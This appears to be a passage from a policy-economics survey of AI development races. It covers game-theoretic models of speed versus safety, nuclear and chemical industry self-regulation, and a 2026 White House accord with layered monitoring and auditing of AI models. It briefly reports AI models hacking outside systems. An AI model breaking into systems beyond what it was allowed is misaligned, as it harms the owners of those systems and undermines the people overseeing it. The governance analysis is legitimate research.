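In Polborn's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the developer stronger against its rivals, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. The risk to everyone depends only on the least restricted technology. A developer that is more cautious than its rivals therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer, so every developer loosens its restrictions as far as the one that most wants to win.

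If the risk rises steadily as developers loosen their restrictions, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)av)].

Here *N* is the number of developers, *v* is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and *a* measures how decisive a small advantage is. The table uses *v* = 0.1, so a developer would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk only if its chance of winning rose by at least ten points.

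| Developers | Chance of catastrophe, a = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, a = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Developers who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win can still run a more than 40% risk of it. The risk is highest with two rivals, because with more of them a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Polborn points out that dying is just as bad for a player no matter how many others die.

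These are also the best outcomes the developers can reach without an agreement. If they all abandon restraint completely, none gains by becoming careful alone, so they may stay that way.

The reassuring result about the number of developers depends on the newcomers being no keener to win than the existing firms. With *a* = 3, if three more developers join the first two and one of the newcomers values winning three times as much as the others, the risk rises from 6.7% to 12%. In practice, a larger field is more likely to include such a developer.

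A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

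When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects to lose by building it. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, which would be worth $1 trillion to the winner, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $2 trillion. The winner expects to lose $500 billion. But if a firm drops out and a rival builds AGI with the same odds, the firm that dropped out expects to lose $1 trillion. So each firm stays in the race, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

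This could explain why AI companies warn about a danger while adding to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm may support regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

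In the same model, the effect of limiting developers' resources depends on how many firms compete. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because a firm can do more safety work without falling behind, but they make it more dangerous when there are many.

### Does a bigger catastrophe deter developers?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers wouldn't slow down even if the possible disaster were larger. In the model, two competitors, which could be companies or countries, each decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *p*, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize worth *V*. If it isn't safe, both lose *L*.

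The competitor that deploys first expects pV − (1 − p)L − I. The other expects −(1 − p)L, because it gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe. Since the expected catastrophe appears in both payoffs, it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever

V > I/p.

Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if *V* is greater than (I + (1 − p)L)/p. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe.

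| Each competitor's loss in a catastrophe | Prize at which they deploy | Prize at which deployment breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $111 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $111 billion | $11.2 trillion |

When the prize lies between these two values, the competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger catastrophe widens this range but doesn't make any competitor delay deployment.

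The prospect of a larger catastrophe can even speed up a developer that trusts itself more than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90% chance, a potential loss of $10 trillion adds $500 billion to its expected gain from going first.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one competitor waits, the other deploys at that same moment. If the rival would wait too, the choice is between deploying now and deploying a safer AGI later, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Tan's view, that model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's own result applies once the race is under way.

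In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Once either firm's capabilities do, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

To see when the firms hold back, suppose safety research moves at half of a firm's top speed. At top speed, a firm's progress raises its own annual profit growth by 20 percentage points and lowers its rival's by 10. If both firms race at top speed instead of keeping pace with safety research, each one's annual profit growth is 5 points higher. If a leader slows to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing, the leader's annual profit growth falls by 10 points.

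| Risk of disaster once ahead of safety research | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race |
| 5% to 10% a year | They race if each expects the other to race, but both can hold back |
| Above 10% a year | They can hold back, and constant racing is no longer stable |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but a firm that slows down alone can't count on its rival to follow. *The Selfish Moratorium* makes the related point that countries may have a selfish interest in a moratorium under some conditions.

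Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that speeds up in private can build a lead before its rival can respond. Suppose investors discount future profits at 30% a year and the other figures stay the same. With a 7% annual risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that both firms can hold back only if each discovers the other's progress within about two years. At 6%, the limit is less than eleven months. Above 10%, both firms can hold back however long discovery takes, because disaster is too likely for a secret lead to be worth having. Each firm must also judge whether its rival will behave rationally. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, studies this problem.

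These results conflict with Tan's less than they seem to. A higher probability of disaster restrains firms in both models, because a ruined firm can't enjoy its profits or its prize. In Tan's example, lowering the chance of safe AGI from 90% to 50% raises the prize needed for deployment from $111 billion to $200 billion. But firms in both models have no reason to care how many other people the disaster would hurt. Tan compares the race with what would be best for society, but counts only the two competitors as society.

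### How much safety must a month's delay buy?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the world for a racing lab to accept the delay. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A lab that uses a larger share finishes sooner but has less time to learn how to keep its models safe.

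Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Delay can lower the total because safety knowledge builds up. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But delay also adds months of exposure to models that are already dangerous, so it isn't always worthwhile.

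Let *V* be the cut in cumulative hazard if every lab takes one more month. If only one of *N* labs does so, the hazard falls by V/N, since that lab's models create only one Nth of it. The lab weighs this cut against two costs:

- **Later profits.** Everything it hopes to earn arrives a month later, which costs it a fraction *r* of the value.
- **A smaller chance of the prize.** The labs compete for a large commercial prize, and speed improves the odds. The delay costs the lab a fraction k(N − 1)q/N of its expected value. Here *k* measures how strongly the contest rewards speed (it has no connection with the *k* in the care model), and *q* is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

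The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as these costs combined. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)q.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *k* = 0.075 and *q* = 0.5. A month's delay then lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces its expected value by 2.5%. Receiving profits a month later takes off another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. Because one lab's delay achieves only a third of the possible cut in hazard, *V* must be three times that total, or about 8.3%.

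A common rule applies the same limit to every lab at once. It delays all the labs equally, so no lab falls behind the others, and together they get the full reduction in hazard. The only remaining cost is that profits come later, so the labs gain from another month of delay as long as it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%.

| Situation | Smallest cut in hazard that justifies another month | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
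|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all of the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. Labs can spend so little on capabilities and still finish because their computing power doubles every six months.

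The contest and the hazard externality make each other worse. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize. This makes it hard to say which problem matters more. Ending the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but ending it after removing the hazard externality closes only 39%.

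All these figures are scenario inputs or follow from them, not estimates of real labs or risks. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and chose the value of *k* that produces this split. The 8.3% threshold therefore shows how strongly the contest would have to reward speed to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that real contests reward speed that strongly.

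The results change with the assumptions. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk, racing labs would require a cut of only 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's threshold instead of 33 times. If the risk were below about 11.8%, or the takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of *k* would produce the assumed race. The direction of the result depends less on these assumptions. A lab that bears part of the danger and can win a prize by arriving early will go faster than the labs would jointly choose.

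One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule on speed. If one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capabilities only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

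In this model, publishing everything would be as effective as a common rule. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up the whole industry. Each lab would then face all the hazard its research added. But real labs publish late and keep much of their work private, and rivals abroad could use whatever they published.

### Why the models disagree about the number of firms

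In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In Polborn's model, the chance falls as more firms join. Mergers that reduced five developers to two would therefore lower the risk in Gan's model and raise it in Polborn's.

| Model | What determines the risk | Effect of more firms |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's safety level | Usually more risk |
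| Polborn | The least cautious firm | Less risk beyond two firms |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms divide fixed resources between speed and safety | More risk |
| Tan | How long safety research lasts before the first deployment | None beyond two firms |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How far the leader is ahead of safety research | Not studied (two firms only) |
| Gan | The hazards of all the labs combined | More risk |

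Polborn and Gan model the reward for getting ahead in almost the same way, and in both models a small lead is less likely to decide the contest when there are more rivals. The models differ in how much a firm adds to the risk by becoming less careful. In Polborn's model, a firm that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk by the full amount, however many rivals it has. In Gan's main scenario, each lab contributes an equal share of a fixed total risk. One of five labs therefore affects only a fifth of the risk, so it has less reason to be careful than one of two.

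Gan also considers a version in which each lab creates a fixed amount of hazard. In this version, a racing lab's threshold is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three labs, each becomes slightly more willing to wait, as Polborn would expect. But total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

Polborn's assumption fits the atomic bomb, because if one bomb doesn't set fire to the atmosphere, a second bomb of the same size won't either. Gan's version, with a fixed hazard for each lab, fits accidents that happen independently, such as a mistake by one lab's security team. AI probably involves both kinds of risk. Developers may share a hidden flaw, but each also has its own staff and computers that could fail.

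The effect of going from two firms to one is less controversial. A single developer in Polborn's model takes no risk, because strength is useful only for beating rivals. This is too optimistic, since a real monopolist would also want a better product to sell. In Gan's model, a single lab behaves like three labs under a common rule. Both results assume that no new rival can enter. A national monopoly might not end the race, because developers compete across borders and governments increasingly treat AI as strategically important, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

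### What a single developer would still ignore

In Gan's main scenario, replacing three developers with one would lower the threshold for another month's delay from 8.3% to 0.25%. But Gan counts only what the labs stand to lose, and acknowledges that losses to others would change what is best for society.

An extension of the model, which is an illustration and not part of Gan's paper, shows how. Let *S* be the present value of everything the industry stands to gain. Let *D* be the value of what outsiders will keep unless a catastrophe strikes, whenever advanced AI arrives. Another month's delay costs the industry *rS* in later profits. It also cuts cumulative hazard by *V*, which is worth V(S + D) because both the industry and outsiders are safer. Society therefore gains from the delay if

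V ≥ rS/(S + D).

If outsiders have nine times as much at stake as the industry, the best threshold is 0.025%, a tenth of the single developer's.

Outsiders may also want AI to arrive soon, for example because it could lead to new medicines. If they stand to gain *G* from its arrival, delay costs r(S + G), and the best threshold becomes

r(S + G)/(S + G + D).

| Who decides, and what they count | Smallest cut in hazard that justifies another month |
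|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% |
| A single developer, counting only its own stake | 0.25% |
| Society, if outsiders also gain from AI (D = 9S, G = 9S) | 0.13% |
| Society, if outsiders only have something to lose (D = 9S) | 0.025% |

A large *G* brings society's threshold closer to the developer's but never above it, as long as outsiders are no more impatient than investors. But some outsiders might be more impatient. A patient who will die within two years without a new drug has good reason to want AI sooner. If enough people were in that position, a single developer could be too slow for society.

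In this scenario, concentration or a common rule cuts the risk from 75% to 6%. Taking outsiders into account could therefore lower it by at most another six percentage points. But a 6% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would still mean about 480 million expected deaths.

A single developer may also lose less in a catastrophe than Gan assumes. In the model, a catastrophe destroys everything the developer hopes to earn. If it would destroy only a fifth of that, a cut in hazard would be worth a fifth as much to the developer, and its threshold would rise from 0.25% to 1.25%. The threat of the developer's own ruin is therefore a better safeguard against human extinction than against a disaster that kills millions of people but leaves the developer in business.

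The size of the developer's stake doesn't affect its own threshold, because what it loses from a month's delay and what it gains from a lower risk of ruin are both proportional to that stake. The stake mattered in the care model because safety had a fixed price in dollars.

A larger stake brings the developer's choice closer to society's. If outsiders have $18 trillion to lose and gain nothing from early arrival, society's threshold is 0.025% when the developer's stake is $2 trillion and 0.13% when it is $20 trillion. The developer's own threshold is 0.25% in both cases. The bigger developer comes closer to the right decision only because it bears a larger share of the possible loss, and it waits no longer than the smaller one would.

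## Can a small number of firms hold one another to safety standards?

A merger or a law could set one pace for every developer. Without either, developers might still police one another out of self-interest, because an accident at one firm may turn the public and the government against the whole industry.

Nuclear power is the usual example. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the backlash damaged the American industry's profits and slowed its expansion, as Trout recounts. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those run by companies that had not had an accident. The disaster also strengthened opposition to nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland.

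Operators lost money because outsiders were afraid, so this penalty doesn't depend on customers. Similarly, Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company also lowered the share prices of others.

For AI developers, the shared danger is probably regulation more than lost sales, since the break-ins of 2026 had little visible effect on revenue.

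### Why it helps to have few firms

Suppose a serious accident at any AI developer would cost the industry $600 billion in lost trust and new restrictions. Suppose also that joint inspections would cost $2 billion a year and cut the annual chance of such an accident from 2% to 1%. The inspections would then reduce the industry's losses from accidents by an average of $6 billion a year.

| Equal-sized developers | Average saving to each | Developers that must share the cost before it pays them |
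|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 billion | 1 |
| 5 | $1.2 billion | 2 |
| 50 | $120 million | 17 |

If there are only two developers, either would pay for the inspections by itself, but if there are 50, each can hope that 17 others will pay, and those that don't may go unnoticed.

Free-riding also affects how careful each firm is. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and saves the industry $3 billion. With two developers, each would take it, because its half of the saving is $1.5 billion. If there were five, each would save only $600 million, so it would skip the precaution and rely on its rivals' reputations. Trout expects the temptation to free-ride to be strong in AI because competition is fierce.

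Even well-intentioned firms can release a dangerous model. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group acts when the others would have held back. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases it is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. Sharing test results would reduce this risk even if no firm wanted to cut corners.

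But firms that share a reputation also have a reason to hide one another's faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. A few firms can also agree to do less, as the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

### The nuclear operators' own inspectors

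American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, and all of them joined. Rees (1994) tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other*. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experts on loan from other operators. The team spends about two weeks watching how people work and checking procedures. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the operators' chief executives at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade therefore has to face the other executives, whose businesses could be hurt by an accident at that plant.

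INPO relies mainly on this peer pressure, but the regulator and the industry's insurer can impose stronger sanctions. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence. In one case that Trout takes from Rees, INPO got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the commission. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells policies only to INPO members and uses the inspections when it sets premiums.

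A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. It's hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined, so there is no comparison group, and the commission was tightening its own rules at the same time. Owners also had their own reason to prevent shutdowns, because each one cost them money.

Insurance alone had not prevented the accident. Operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of ordinary insurance companies. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at getting firms to police one another. One accident is weak evidence for that, especially since nobody knows how many accidents American Nuclear Insurers had prevented.

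### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a much deadlier warning in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members largely assessed themselves, and in the early years the association didn't expel companies for ignoring the codes.

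King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. After the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members.

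Responsible Care may have attracted companies that wanted its good name without doing the safety work it required. Barnett and King found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other chemical companies' share prices. If this happened more because investors felt reassured than because companies behaved better, the programme had weakened the fear of such losses that was supposed to make members careful.

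Two later studies show that the programme's effects depended on the kind of harm. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, the same researchers found that membership made accidents about 69% less likely, or roughly three fewer a year for every 100 plants.

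The size of the second estimate is uncertain because it depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. The contrast is plausible, though, because an explosion wrecks the member's own plant and frightens the public, while steady emissions do neither. The second result is the more encouraging one for catastrophic AI risk, since it suggests that firms can restrain one another even without formal sanctions when the danger is sudden, visible and harmful to them too.

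In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside certification of members' safety and environmental management. The two studies mostly cover earlier years, so they can't show whether this helped. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) provides some evidence on expulsion. It compared four trade associations' programmes and found that the forestry and paper industry's programme, which did expel members, attracted cleaner companies rather than dirtier ones.

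### Why the nuclear programme was stronger

The number of firms doesn't explain the difference very well. INPO began with several dozen operators, far more than there are frontier developers. But it covered all of them, so no operator could run a reactor without being inspected, whereas a chemical company could stay out of the trade association.

INPO was also the only inspector, so operators couldn't switch to a more lenient one if they disliked their grade, whereas New York drivers can choose another garage. A bad grade could lead to higher insurance premiums or trouble with the regulator. Trout cites research by Gunningham and Rees, who argue that operators kept up their standards partly because stricter regulation was a constant threat.

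INPO also benefited from limited competition among its members. In 1979 most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies whose prices the government controlled, so an operator didn't lose customers by teaching another how to run a safer plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars. INPO survived when electricity markets were later opened to competition, and Hausman's study found that safety did not decline at the affected reactors, but their owners still weren't racing to invent a better reactor.

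### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

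1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It should also make sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

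The second layer may be weak by itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer could help if the committee hears such warnings directly.

The accord contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

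Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. These deadlines are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

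| | INPO | Responsible Care at first | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every American operator | Companies in the trade association | Six companies |
| Who checks | One body for the whole industry | Mostly the company itself | An auditor the company hires, and internal teams |
| Who learns the result | Other chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | Mostly the company | The company's board, with no duty to publish |
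| What failure can lead to | Higher premiums, dismissals or a lost licence | No formal sanction in practice | No penalty in the accord |

The accord lets each company choose its auditor, which risks the kind of leniency that Bennett and colleagues found among New York's garages. The six companies could reduce this risk by jointly hiring one auditor or letting the government assign auditors. The accord also allows them to develop common standards at regular meetings. They already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO.

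Developers do face some official pressure. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead a new task force on AI (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that breaks a public safety promise might face legal risk even without a penalty in the accord.

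But Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI development. Nuclear operators that ignored INPO faced a regulator that could shut them down. Trump has ruled out measures much milder than a shutdown for AI companies, although Congress and the states could still act.

**The accord also leaves every company free to go as fast as it likes.** Gan finds that it therefore would not slow a race, and that faster racing would undo part of the benefit of better audits. For example, if audits made safety research 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the risk in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capabilities instead of 50%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, so the result is about the incentive to race and doesn't show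 that the accord is useless.

### Proposals to limit speed

Several of the companies' leaders say they want to go further. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

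Firms would find it harder to keep a promise to go slowly than a promise to hire an auditor. In Gan's model, once every lab has slowed to the agreed pace, each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, the threat that rivals will resume racing can keep both firms slow. The leader in their version pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research, and it may have to let its rival catch up. That might be hard to explain to investors who were told the company would win the race.

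Any such deal also needs a way to measure speed. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

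Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous, much as BP's refineries improved their injury rates while process safety got worse.

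The exchange is still a better sign than silence, because INPO's peer pressure depended on operators seeing comparable figures. Competitors that publish the same figure can at least argue about whether it is the right measure.

**Would limits protect the companies that propose them?** Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of pacing say government intervention would mainly shield incumbents and their profits. This is plausible. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its revenue at its recent rate, while a start-up with annual sales of $50 million would spend all of its revenue. Regular meetings also give competitors a chance to discuss prices.

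A rule can protect incumbents and also reduce risk. Keeley's argument about banks implies that protected profits might make incumbents more careful. The design of the rule matters more than who proposed it. A limit on the most capable models restricts the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up, whereas an expensive licence for every developer burdens smaller companies most and helps the leaders stay ahead.

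American competition law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan points out that the Justice Department weighs the effects of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan would treat agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

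### Developers outside the agreement

INPO's members ran every commercial reactor in the country, and nobody could secretly build another. But the accord's six signatories don't include Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, no auditor can take them back, and anyone with suitable computers can run the model and remove its safeguards.

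A three-month lead would not allow a long pause. Followers learn from leaders, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did, but the signatories could hardly expect to wait for years and stay ahead. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, but it does consider a limited delay. If a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most twelve months, the risk falls from 75% to 47%, compared with 6% without that limit. A limited agreement would therefore still reduce the risk substantially in that scenario, provided outsiders didn't cause the catastrophe.

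After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators to extend peer review across borders. It reviews plants in many countries, but no worldwide regulator backs it. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member. This shows that a company can belong to such a body and still neglect a fatal weakness, though one failure doesn't prove that the reviews are useless.

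Governments have only begun to cooperate on AI. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. But Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate much while America was ahead.

Nvidia signed the accord and supplies chips to many developers, so it could in principle add pressure by refusing to sell to companies that failed an audit, much as NEIL refuses to insure operators outside INPO. The accord doesn't call for this. Nvidia would lose sales and risk an antitrust case, and its refusal wouldn't stop developers that use other chips.

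### Would there be time to learn?

The Three Mile Island accident frightened nuclear operators into reform while leaving nearly all of them in business and their neighbours largely unharmed. AI developers might not get such a warning before a catastrophe, and a catastrophe that killed most people would leave no industry to reform. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is 10% if frightening but limited accidents are nine times as common as catastrophes, and 50% if the two are equally common.

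A bigger disaster doesn't necessarily produce a better response. The Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people and led to a voluntary programme with weak enforcement, while the far less harmful accident at Three Mile Island led to INPO.

AI developers have already had a warning in the break-ins of 2026, and they signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the first. They responded faster than the nuclear operators did, but with a much weaker arrangement. INPO then took about a decade to cut unplanned shutdowns from seven a year to one, whereas in Gan's main scenario racing labs get through the whole takeoff period in 18 months.
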